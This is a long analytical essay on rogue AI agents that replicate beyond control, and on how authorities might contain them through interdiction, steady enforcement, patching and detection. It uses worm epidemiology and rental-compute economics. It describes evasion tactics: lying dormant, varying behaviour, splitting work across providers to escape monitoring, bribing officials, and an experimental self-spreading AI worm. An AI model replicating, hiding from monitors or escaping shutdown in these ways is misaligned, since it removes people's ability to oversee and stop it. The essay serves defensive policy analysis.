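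Kapoor and Narayanan document how such powers can spread. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a danger because criminals could use it to hide their communications. It imposed export controls, proposed that the software give the authorities a way in, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

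However, they are arguing against nonproliferation, which is a form of prevention, and their objections don't automatically apply to action against an agent already at large. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible, and bypasses normal government procedures. A court order freezing the account of an agent that has already robbed people does none of these things, while cutting off every customer who might be an agent does at least the first two. So their case is strong against sweeping or precautionary interdiction but weak against ordinary, targeted interdiction.

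Escalation between states is a more serious worry when the agent's machines are abroad. Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with an entrenched AI will require either international coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. A government that disables computers in a rival country might say it was removing a rogue AI, but the rival would have no other evidence of its intentions. Hardening its own hospitals would not threaten anyone. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also from RAND, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mazarr is writing about a race between the United States and China towards superintelligence, but the risk of misunderstanding would be similar.

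Resilience can also make interdiction less harmful. Gruetzemacher recommends backup arrangements for food, medicines and power so that the public could get through an emergency shutdown, and expects leaders to be more willing to order one if they know the harm will be manageable. Better defences therefore weaken the objection that interdiction would cause too much collateral damage. That objection supports building resilience first more than it supports relying on resilience alone.

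### When there is no victim to harden

The main objection to relying on resilience, raised by defenders of the growth argument, is that some income, such as pay for honest programming work, involves no victim. Selling attack software to criminals is a less obvious case, because the agent would keep the payment even if better defences made the buyer's attack fail. Repeated failures would eventually put buyers off, so resilience would reduce this income indirectly and after a delay. It can't stop a human supporter who wants the agent to survive from giving it money.

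Harm can also bypass the defences of individual victims. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Both are sensible, but a supplier that turns down a suspicious order is withholding supplies rather than protecting its own systems from attack, which is closer to interdiction. The disagreement about whether resilience is enough is therefore partly about definitions. If "resilience" includes refusing a rogue AI the things it needs, many people who favour interdiction could accept that resilience is enough.

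Under the narrower definition, the view can still partly explain what would limit a rogue AI's income. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that once people automate a task, its cost and value tend to fall drastically. They are writing about human jobs, but the same process would cut a rogue agent's profits. If legal AI services sell programming for little more than the cost of the computing, an agent that rents its machines at the market price has almost nothing left to save. It also has to hide what it is, and many customers won't want to buy from a seller they can't identify or sue.

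An agent running on hijacked machines could undercut legal services. But if the machines' owners evict it quickly, it has to rent computing power, and competition then keeps its profit margin thin. Quick eviction and competition together make the best case that resilience is enough, because they could stop the agent's growth without anyone refusing its money. They would also leave honest work, which does little harm, as the agent's main way to keep running.

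The answer depends on market conditions that defenders don't control. If demand for AI outgrows the supply of chips, prices for AI work can stay well above costs for months, and the agent only has to find one profitable niche. A supporter could also pay its rent. In those cases, patching every computer in the world would not stop the agent from growing. Anyone unwilling to accept that risk needs some interdiction, even if only a cloud provider closing a paying customer's account.

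## The view that steady enforcement can hold rogue AIs at a low level

Banks, cloud providers and police close accounts, freeze money and seize servers every day to deal with online crime. They have never come close to ending it, but criminals haven't taken over the internet either. Some researchers think the same could be true of rogue AIs. There would always be some, but routine policing would keep them too few to be more than an expensive nuisance.

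Kraprayoon and colleagues' IAPS report is about very capable agents that can run whole hacking campaigns without human help. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the report, says such agents must at least be able to carry out operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that even if these agents were loose and trying to multiply, a concerted effort by the authorities could keep them in check, much as police forces now do with cybercriminals. The agents would become the "roaches of the internet". They would tend to overrun any unprotected computing cluster, but constant pressure would stop them from spreading further.

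Most of the resulting incidents would probably be what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls deviations, which cause some harm or inconvenience but too little to count as a national-level event. Kraprayoon and colleagues say enforcement could achieve this, and they list conditions under which it would fail.

### What this view concedes and what it denies

Closing an agent's account and seizing its servers are both forms of interdiction, so this view is incompatible with the idea that resilience is enough. Its supporters also accept much of the growth argument, because they expect the agents to multiply if enforcement stops.

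On this view, enforcement can continue at a steady level without having to grow or end in one decisive campaign. Suppose there are 100 copies and their number doubles every three months. After one month there would be about 126. If enforcers remove 26 copies every month, or about one in five, the population stays at about 100 for as long as they continue. They would have to disable every copy only if they wanted to eliminate the population, although Air and colleagues, who ran Palisade's replication experiments, write that every copy must be disabled.

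The workload depends on how early enforcement starts. Holding the population at 10,000 copies would mean removing 2,600 a month, which is the same share but a hundred times as many cases. The workload also depends heavily on how fast the copies multiply. If they doubled every week, their number would grow about twentyfold in a month, and enforcers would have to remove 95% of them to keep the population level.

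People who hold this view settle for containment because elimination looks very hard. Kraprayoon and colleagues expect it to be extraordinarily difficult to shut an agent down permanently once it has machines in many countries. They point out that large botnets stay active for years despite aggressive enforcement, and underground markets such as Silk Road came back within months of a shutdown.

METR agrees that elimination would be hard, but is less optimistic about containment. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of METR's analysis of rogue replication, METR thinks the authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert security skills. It also sees no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching the scale of thousands or millions of human workers. But METR's researchers disagree about whether minimally capable agents would get past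 the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about how many agents there would be, since both expect some to survive.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the separate problem that no single party has the authority to shut down a population of agents spread across many organisations. Steady enforcement can work without such an authority, because each provider can close accounts on its own machines. However, an agent evicted by a strict provider can move to a lax one, so closing its account removes it from the population only if it fails to find another machine.

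### Why early rogue agents may burn out

Enforcers may have less to do than the growth argument suggests, because some rogue agents could fail on their own. Kraprayoon and colleagues think the first ones may struggle to cover their running costs and die out before they do significant damage. There may be no stable population to police if spare computing power is scarce or other AI agents outcompete the rogue ones.

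An agent that can fund itself also has to stay rogue. A traditional computer worm follows fixed instructions, but an AI agent interprets its goals as it works, and those goals could drift over months. Its developer may try to regain control or shut it down. Some malicious programs, including the WannaCry worm and the Mozi botnet, contained kill switches that their developers or outsiders used to disable them. A rogue agent would have to lack such a switch, disable it, or have a developer who refused to use it.

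Kraprayoon and colleagues don't know whether drift would make an agent more or less dangerous. It could return to ordinary behaviour, or whatever first made it go wrong could keep pushing it in a harmful direction. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent that started with a harmless purpose but needs steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays much better, and gradually move into it. The illegal work would do more harm, but it would also create victims with a reason to report the agent.

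Drift is probably a weaker check on a population than on a single agent. If copies drift in different directions, some will stop earning money and lose their machines. Those that still earn and copy themselves could rebuild the population even if most copies failed. Drift might make the population's goals harder to predict without reducing its numbers for long.

Burn-out could also give false reassurance. Kraprayoon and colleagues warn that there may be no clear signal when agents become able to sustain themselves, and that they could become difficult to shut down soon afterwards. If the first ten rogue agents all ran out of money, that would be weak evidence that an eleventh with a better model would too.

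### How far the comparison with cybercriminals holds

The case for steady enforcement relies heavily on the record with human criminals, but several things that limit criminals don't apply to a program.

The most obvious way enforcement limits crime among people is through fear of punishment. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, doubts that the prospect of arrest would deter AI agents as easily: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." An agent might still avoid crimes likely to get it shut down, but this would make it more careful rather than persuade it to give up. Rohlf also thought in 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

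Jailing a gang member also does more damage to a criminal gang than deleting a copy does to a population of AI agents. When the police jail a skilled hacker, the gang loses that person's skills for years and has to find a replacement it trusts. Every other copy of an agent still has the same skills after a provider deletes one, and replacing the deleted copy costs only as much as another machine.

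People also get tired and run short of resources. Just Security cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operators in Ukraine used up their initial technical resources within weeks of the invasion and turned to much less sophisticated methods. A program doesn't tire, and it can run many operations at once, while a human crew has to choose its targets. Criminals also spend much of what they make on themselves, and some retire on it. A rogue AI could spend everything left after its running costs on more copies.

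Deterrence still has some effect because a rogue AI depends on people. Those who rent it machines, exchange its cryptocurrency or own the building where its chips are can go to prison. But the threat of prison won't deter a supplier who doesn't know that the customer is an AI. Even the major cloud providers currently do only basic checks, mainly to confirm that the customer can pay, according to Kraprayoon and colleagues.

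It may also be hard to decide whom to punish for the agent's own conduct. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that traditional legal categories work poorly when interactions between agents lead to unlawful behaviour that nobody planned. This is a bigger problem for courts than for providers, who can close an account without proving that anyone is guilty.

In other ways a program is easier to police than a person. It has no right to a trial and doesn't need to be imprisoned. Investigators who capture a copy can run it thousands of times in a laboratory to learn how to detect it. Kraprayoon and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys, though more capable agents may be harder to fool.

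Even where the comparison holds, it is stronger evidence that rogue AIs would persist than that they would do little harm. Rohlf cites estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. Its hackers have little to fear from foreign police while they stay at home, so they resemble a rogue AI more closely than an ordinary fraudster does. A stable population of rogue AIs could still cost its victims that much every year.

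### Why detection comes first

Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend four layers of protection: delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, defending likely targets, detecting hostile agents, and disrupting them, for example by cutting off their computing power and money. Two months later, in May, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argued that detection should be the priority.

Their main reason is that the other layers depend on detection. Nobody can shut down an agent's machines without first identifying them, and defenders can't adapt to an attack they haven't noticed. Governments also have almost no data on how common such agents are, so they can't judge how much to spend on countering them. This is a serious gap for a containment policy, because enforcers who remove 26 copies a month are succeeding if there are 100 copies but failing badly if there are 10,000.

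Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite modelling in which even modest improvements in detection greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Each layer of defence forces the attacker to try again, and each attempt is another opportunity to catch it.

In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was backed by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed within roughly ten days and banned the accounts. It could see the whole campaign because the attackers had relied on its model. Detection may get harder, however. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect future attackers to divide their work among several providers, so that each one sees only a fragment. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider is monitoring its use.

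They also expect agents to vary their code and behaviour. An ordinary botnet does the same thing on every machine, so a single patch or detection rule can stop all of it. That may not work on agents that adapt at each step. The proposed remedies include decoy systems to attract AI attackers, verifiable identities for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an international exchange where companies can share warnings.

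These tools are designed to find attackers. An agent that earns its money from honest programming work has no reason to touch a decoy or connect to a power station. Enforcement would therefore tend to remove the most harmful agents first, which is sensible, but quiet ones would make up a growing share of those left. The authorities could see attacks fall for years while the number of agents rose. To find the quiet agents, they would have to look at who rents computing power. That should become easier as a population grows, because thousands of machines leave more traces than one, unless the copies split into small groups that look unrelated.

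### What would upset the balance

Kraprayoon and colleagues say continual learning is one development that could end the stalemate. Today, training a new model from scratch takes resources on the scale of a leading AI company, which a rogue agent is unlikely to have. If future models could keep learning from experience using few resources, an agent might use its resources to become more capable, then use its new capabilities to get more resources. Defenders might still keep up, because AI companies could use the same methods with far more computing power and no need to hide. But the companies might release their defensive systems more slowly to make sure they were safe.

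The other danger Kraprayoon and colleagues discuss is protection from a government. In Myanmar, scam centres earn millions of dollars, possibly billions, for the local militias that let them operate. A rogue AI could offer a similar deal to corrupt officials or an armed group in a weak state, and might eventually become a "digital warlord" with more power than the local government. Kraprayoon and colleagues think stronger states are less likely to shelter a rogue AI, since it could turn on them and other countries might threaten them for harbouring it. They see North Korea as a possible exception because it already funds its weapons programme through cybercrime.

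They call these scenarios highly speculative. The agent would need excellent negotiating skills, and might have to pose as a human gang or find human partners. It would also have to withstand attempts by major powers to take it over. Bribing one official to ignore a warehouse full of chips would be much easier than forming an alliance with a government, and that protection could be enough to put some copies out of reach.

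Enforcement could also fail if the workload is too large. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to attack many targets in different industries at once, which would strain police forces that are already short of staff. A force that can handle hundreds of copies might then remove a smaller share of them as their number rises.

Keeping the number of rogue agents low only keeps the harm low if each agent's attacks are limited. Most criminals want money, so they have little reason to destroy the economy they live off. Kraprayoon and colleagues point out that a rogue agent built for military use might keep its original destructive goals and might not share the fear of retaliation that restrains governments. Even if police kept the number of such agents low, the few that remained could still cause a disaster.

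## Whether patching alone can stop self-spreading software

The work police would face and the harm victims would suffer depend on how fast a rogue AI's copies reach new machines and how fast people remove them. For an agent that hijacks the machines it runs on, computer scientists have a theory borrowed from the study of infectious disease, and records of real outbreaks going back to 1988. Many of the records concern worms, which spread without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Worms are much simpler than AI agents, but owners can fight both by patching machines the program hasn't reached and cleaning machines it has.

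### Vulnerable, infected and immune machines

The model sorts machines into three groups. A vulnerable machine is one the program could take over but hasn't yet. An infected machine runs a copy of the program and tries to spread it. An immune machine is one the program can't take over, usually because its owner has installed a patch. *V*, *I* and *M* are the shares of machines in each group, so *V* + *I* + *M* = 1.

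Three rates move machines between the groups:

- the spread rate *b*, the number of machines that one infected machine would take over per day if all the others were vulnerable
- the cleaning rate *r*, the fraction of infected machines that owners clean each day, so that a copy survives for 1/*r* days on average
- the patching rate *q*, the fraction of vulnerable machines that owners patch each day

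An infected machine wastes some of its attempts on machines that are immune or already infected, so it takes over only *b* × *V* new ones a day. The infected share therefore changes each day by

change in *I* = *b* × *V* × *I* − *r* × *I*

The outbreak grows while *b* × *V* is greater than *r*, and shrinks once it is smaller.

The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes when every other machine is vulnerable. It causes *b* a day for 1/*r* days, so

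R0 = *b* / *r*

If only a share *V* of machines is vulnerable, each infected machine causes R0 × *V* new infections. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, so a program can't keep spreading if the immune share is greater than 1 − 1/R0. *Immunization of complex networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, derives a threshold of the same form for networks where every machine has about the same number of connections.

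Suppose that each copy makes two more per day. The share of machines that must be immune then depends on how long a copy survives:

| Average survival of a copy | R0 | Immune share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 | 95% |
| 5 days | 10 | 90% |
| 1 day | 2 | 50% |
| 12 hours | 1 | none |

If copies survive for ten days, owners have to patch nearly every machine, including forgotten ones, to stop the spread, but patching half is enough if copies survive for only one day. Removing copies faster can therefore make up for a lot of missing patches.

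### Patching without cleaning

If nobody cleans infected machines, *r* is zero and the infected share can't fall, because the only term left in the equation adds infections. Patching caps the outbreak by removing targets, but every machine the program has already taken over stays infected.

The cap can still be worth having. Suppose a worm starts on one of a million machines and each copy makes two more a day, while owners patch a tenth of the remaining vulnerable machines each day from the moment it appears. The worm infects about 36% of the machines before it runs out of targets. If owners patch five times as fast, it stops at about 55 machines. The difference is so large because the worm grows exponentially while it has plenty of targets, and fast patching ends that period early.

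Those 55 copies would be harmless if they could never attack a patched machine, but if they found another way in, the outbreak would start again with 55 copies instead of one.

Once no vulnerable machines are left, cleaning a tenth of the infected machines each day halves their number about once a week. But cleaning a machine without patching it leaves it vulnerable to reinfection. If owners only clean, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, which is 95% when R0 is 20. To end an outbreak, they must clean fast enough to bring R0 below 1 or also patch enough machines.

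### When new flaws keep appearing

So far an immune machine has stayed immune. In practice researchers and attackers keep finding new flaws, so let *f* be the fraction of immune machines that become vulnerable again each day. If owners patch each machine when they clean it, but leave uninfected machines alone, the infected share settles at

*I* = (1 − 1/R0) × *f* / (*f* + *r*)

This is an endemic equilibrium, a steady level at which new infections balance recoveries. Suppose an immune machine becomes vulnerable again after 100 days on average. With two new copies a day and ten days of survival, about 8.6% of machines are infected at any time, compared with about 0.5% if copies survive for one day.

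Owners can eliminate the program altogether if they also patch uninfected machines fast enough. When no infections are present, patching and new flaws balance at *q* × *V* = *f* × *M*, so there are *q*/*f* immune machines for every vulnerable one. The program dies out if that ratio is greater than R0 − 1, or

*q* > *f* × (R0 − 1)

In the example with R0 = 20, owners have to patch within about five days of each new flaw, while with R0 = 2 they have 100 days. Hospitals and water companies that take months to install a patch could not meet the five-day deadline, but they might meet the 100-day one if they, or somebody else, could clean infected machines within a day.

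### Machines with many connections

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White applied this kind of model to computer viruses in 1991. According to *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003), they found that limited defences work as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. Evidence from real offices fitted this quite well. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White found that only a small fraction of known viruses had caused real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. The viruses that did spread did so more slowly than exponential growth would predict, which they attributed to people exchanging software mainly with others close to them. In *Computers and epidemiology* (1993), Kephart, White and Chess concluded that viruses were far less common than many had claimed.

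The theory did not easily explain why some viruses lasted so long while infecting so few machines. It predicted that a virus below the threshold would die out quickly and that one well above it would infect a large share of machines. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) analysed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. The surviving viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers.

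Their explanation is that a few machines have far more connections than the rest. These hubs are easy to infect because so many others can reach them, and once infected they can reach many others. On a network of this kind, the threshold depends on the average of the *squares* of the numbers of connections, which a few hubs can make enormous:

critical spread rate per connection = average connections / average of squared connections

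Suppose that in every hundred machines, 99 have two connections and one has 200. The average number of connections is about 4, but the average of the squares is about 404. To persist, a virus then needs to spread along each connection only about one twenty-fifth as fast as it would if every machine had four connections. In an infinitely large network with the right mix of hubs, the threshold falls to zero and any virus can persist, though a slow one infects very few machines.

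Robert May and Alun Lloyd soon pointed out that real networks are finite, which limits how many connections a hub can have and restores a threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani accepted this in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, but calculated that even with only 10,000 machines, the threshold can still be about a tenth of what it would be without hubs. Lloyd also objected, in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, that their model lets a machine catch the same virus again after its owner has cleaned it. This affects whether a virus can persist more than whether it can break out, because the threshold formula is the same when machines become permanently immune.

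Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that the internet's clustered structure also gives defenders some protection, because a machine's neighbours tend to be connected to each other.

Hubs also change which machines owners should patch. In simulations by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, eliminating the virus from a large hub network required immunising practically every machine when machines were chosen at random, but only 16% when the best-connected were chosen first. On a map of part of the real internet, immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut infections by less than half.

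It isn't clear how much of this applies to a rogue AI. A worm that picks internet addresses at random can try to infect any machine from any other, so hubs matter little and the simpler model fits better. Hubs matter more for a program that spreads through e-mail contacts, stolen passwords or a company's internal links. A rogue AI could look for hubs, but defenders know where many of them are and could secure them first.

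### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, a little over two weeks after Microsoft released a patch. An improved version started spreading on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, peaking at 2,000 a minute. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), report that recovering from it and its successors cost an estimated $2.6 billion.

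The first outbreak ended because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, not because defenders stopped it. Rebooting a computer removed the worm but left the computer vulnerable, and attacks were so frequent that the worm infected some machines while their owners were installing the patch.

On 1 August the worm began spreading again, as national news coverage had predicted. Moore and colleagues had been checking a random sample of 10,000 of the originally infected computers each day, and 32% had the patch by then. The second outbreak infected about 275,000 computers on its first day, roughly a quarter fewer than the first. The patched share then rose to 64%. By the middle of the month it was 66% in the United Kingdom but only 13% in China. Patching had made the second outbreak smaller, but far too few machines were immune to prevent it, and Moore and colleagues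 concluded that "techniques other than host patching are required".

Slammer spread even faster in January 2003. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000, although a patch had been available for about six months. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and flights.

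Many networks began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, say this relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. They also warn that a similar worm could stop spreading after ten minutes and lie dormant. Investigators would then need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines. A rogue AI that was willing to wait could use the same tactic.

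These thresholds are hard to meet at such speeds. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes, so if cleaning was negligible, each infected machine infected about 27 others a day. To keep R0 below 1, owners would have had to clean each machine within 53 minutes of infection for Code Red, and within 12 seconds for Slammer.

### Blocking the spread between machines

*Internet Quarantine* examines a third option besides patching and cleaning, blocking the worm's traffic from infected machines to vulnerable ones. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable computers and counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% after 24 hours. Blocking the addresses of infected computers worked only if everyone reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. Filtering out traffic that matched the worm's known signature worked if everyone reacted within two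 hours of the worm's first appearance, because one signature stops every copy.

These results assumed that the whole internet took part. When only three quarters of customer networks had filters at their edge, and the filters took two hours to react, the worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept the share below 5%. But a worm ten times as aggressive infected at least 18% even when the 100 largest providers reacted instantly, because it could spread over the 0.3% of routes between networks that they didn't cover.

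A company that filters traffic entering its own network is practising resilience, but a large provider that blocks traffic between other people's computers is doing something closer to interdiction. The simulations suggest that filtering by a few dozen providers can achieve more than filtering by thousands of customers, but only against a fairly slow worm.

Moore and colleagues also note that if every copy looked different, filtering by signature would work no better than blocking infected addresses one at a time. In their simulation, this would reduce the time defenders have to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

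### How slowly people clean up

Defenders had years rather than minutes to respond to Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, but it was still on more than five million computers in early 2011. By then defenders had taken over the internet addresses it contacted for instructions, and its makers eventually abandoned it.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover, even though nobody was running the botnet. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, the number takes about 18 months to halve and almost five years to fall to a tenth.

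Even that rate may overstate how quickly owners cleaned their computers. According to Softpedia's report on the study, cleaning seemed to be slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers, so some infections may have ended only because somebody bought a new machine. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, had also heard from organisations whose cleaned computers caught the worm again after a reboot.

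Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Ireland, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. The Register (2015) reports that the researchers found no evidence that these centres made a difference. Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. The neglect had consequences beyond Conficker, since about 284,000 of the Conficker machines also carried GameOver Zeus, a separate botnet program.

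Self-interest may not be enough to make owners clean hijacked machines. Owners have a strong reason to remove an intruder that locks their files, but little reason to remove one they never notice. A rogue AI that used a small amount of spare computing power and left everything else alone might survive on some machines for years. Someone other than the owner would then have to remove it, which would count as interdiction rather than resilience.

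The Conficker case may make the problem look worse than it is, though. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw the disabled botnet as too small a threat to be worth the effort, and they might have tried harder against an active one. The infected machines were also mostly ordinary computers. An agent that runs on hijacked hardware needs powerful chips, which are expensive and more likely to have a professional administrator who would notice heavy use overnight.

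### A worm that devises its own attacks

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so a machine became immune once its owner had patched the flaws those attacks used. The self-spreading program from Toronto uses an AI model to study each machine it meets and work out an attack to suit it, so patching a fixed set of flaws doesn't make a machine immune to it (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

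The model is an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. The researchers released the program on a sealed-off network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and smaller connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human helping the program. On average, it took over 23.1 machines and copied itself onto 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

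When the program correctly identified a weakness, it managed to exploit it only 44% of the time. Most failures happened because the model got a detail wrong. But other copies kept trying the same machine, each in its own way, until one got in. So a low success rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to if failed attempts don't alert anyone.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the published information about these flaws, the program succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. The ability to exploit new flaws raises *f*, the rate at which immune machines become vulnerable again. A worm with fixed attacks has an *f* close to zero, but for a program that can read about new flaws and use them, *f* depends on how often people publish flaws in any of the machine's software. Owners then have to keep patching indefinitely,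 and fast enough to satisfy *q* > *f* × (R0 − 1).

Guan and colleagues designed the program so that surviving copies could retake a machine after its owner had cleaned it. Even if the owner had fixed the vulnerability that the removed copy used, the machine might still have had another.

The program's growth was much less dramatic than that of the older worms. The number of machines rose roughly in a straight line and then slowed as the program ran short of easy targets. It took about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to do a lot of reasoning for each target. That is equivalent to about four doublings at 30 hours each, which allows a rough comparison:

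| Program | Doubling time | Cleaning time that would keep R0 below 1 | Immune share needed if copies survive 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | more than 99.99% |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | 99.6% |
| Guan and colleagues' program | about 30 hours | about 43 hours | about 82% |

The last row is only an average over the first five days. Growth was close to linear, so each copy must have spread faster than this at first and more slowly later. Still, defenders would have days to respond instead of minutes. Moore and colleagues had argued that worms spread too fast for the older threshold results to help much. At the Toronto program's current speed, those results are relevant again, and cleaning infected machines within a day or two could plausibly stop it. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as chips and models improve.

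The test network was easier for the program to spread through than a real one would be. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, no machine had active defences, and any machine could contact any other. The results therefore don't show how well the program would find rare targets among well-protected machines, or how long it would last if somebody was looking for it. In the model's terms, the experiment measured spread with *V* close to 1 at the start and *r* equal to zero.

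The main runs also simplified computing power by having a shared pool of chips do the reasoning for all the copies, so hijacked machines didn't have to supply it. In a separate test, the program set up a working model on a hijacked machine with a suitable chip in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers say a program that starts with only one such machine may be slower than the main runs suggest.

Unlike a real attacker, the researchers also gave the program no way to hide, and it left obvious traces that ordinary monitoring could detect. A version that hid itself would survive longer on each machine, which would raise R0. If average survival rose from two days to twenty and the program spread at the same rate, R0 would rise tenfold.

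Defenders can use the same abilities. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their program to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does, which would raise *q*. They also recommend dividing networks into small segments so that an infected machine can reach only a few others, which lowers *b*. Owners can do both on their own systems, so a determined organisation could push R0 below 1 on its own network without any interdiction. But the program could survive on a neglected network elsewhere and return whenever a new flaw appeared.

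None of these measures works on machines that a rogue AI rents. An AI that rents its machines can grow only as fast as it earns the money to rent more.

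## How fast a rogue AI could multiply its money and machines

How fast a rogue AI can add rented machines depends on how much each copy earns and how much it costs to start and run.

### From income to doubling time

Suppose *N* copies each earn *w* a month and cost *c* a month to run, and starting one more copy costs *s*. Together they save *N* × (*w* − *c*) in a month, which pays for *N* × (*w* − *c*) / *s* new copies. Dividing by *N* gives the growth rate:

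*g* = (*w* − *c*) / *s*

Suppose an agent rents a machine for $1.50 an hour and earns $2.00 an hour with it. A month has about 730 hours, so each copy takes in $1,460, pays $1,095 in rent and saves $365. If starting another copy costs one month's rent, *g* is 365 / 1,095, or 0.33 a month, and the number of copies doubles about every two months. The table shows the results for different incomes, with the same rent and start-up cost. All the inputs are illustrative.

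| Income per hour | Saved per copy per month | Growth rate per month | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1,095 | 1.00 | doubles every 3 weeks |
| $2.00 | $365 | 0.33 | doubles every 2 months |
| $1.60 | $73 | 0.07 | doubles every 10 months |
| $1.50 | nothing | 0 | stays level |
| $1.40 | loses $73 | none | dies out when its savings are gone |

The first doubling takes a little longer than the formula gives, because a lone copy that earns $2.00 an hour needs three months to save the $1,095 for a second copy. Two copies that pool their savings can pay for a third copy in a month and a half, and the doubling time gradually falls to about 2.1 months.

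A 20% fall in the agent's income, from $2.00 to $1.60, slows its growth fivefold. The agent can grow only by spending the income left after paying rent, and the fall removes four fifths of that. Slower growth would also make other defences last longer. A tenfold cut in the harm each copy does would delay a given level of total harm by about 7 months at the faster growth rate and by almost three years at the slower one.

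The same 20% cut in income would slow a very profitable agent much less. If each copy earned $6.00 an hour, the agent's growth would slow by only 27%. Thin margins can also help the agent when rents fall. If rents fell by 20% to $1.20 and income stayed at $2.00, the growth rate would double.

The start-up cost matters just as much but is harder to estimate. Providers quote prices by the hour, so a new copy may not have to pay a month in advance, but it needs enough money to last until its own income arrives. If the income took a week to arrive, *s* would be about $250 and the agent in the example would double every two weeks. If it took three months, *s* would be nearly $3,300 and doubling would take about six months.

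There is no public report of a rogue AI covering its own costs, so any figure for how fast one doubles has to come from estimates of *w*, *c* and *s*.

### What a machine costs

The rent in the example is realistic for a small model. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100, a data-centre chip that can run such a model, at $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026. They ran a larger model on two of the newer H100 chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions one model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run.

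Even the range of prices for a single A100 greatly affects how fast an agent grows. An agent that earns $2.00 an hour doesn't grow at all if it pays $2 an hour for the GPU, but doubles every three weeks if it pays $1.

If the start-up cost is always one month's rent, growth depends only on the ratio of income to rent, so a larger model with a higher rent has to earn proportionally more to grow at the same rate. An agent that pays $6.50 an hour for two H100s would have to earn about $8.70 an hour to grow as fast as the one in the example.

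*Self-Sovereign Agent* counts other expenses besides rent: outside tools, storage, fees on cryptocurrency payments, and computing wasted on failed attempts. If these came to just $0.25 an hour, they would halve the growth rate in the example. But one chip can usually handle several conversations at once, so a machine may be able to do more than one job at a time.

### What agents earn from running businesses

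Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, published its latest results, from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 5 December 2026. Three of the strongest models thought up 15 businesses and ran them in the real world, and no human was allowed to help. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and e-mail (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026).

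All 15 businesses lost money. The five that Claude Fable 5.2 ran made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each. Gemini 4 Neon's businesses made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little.

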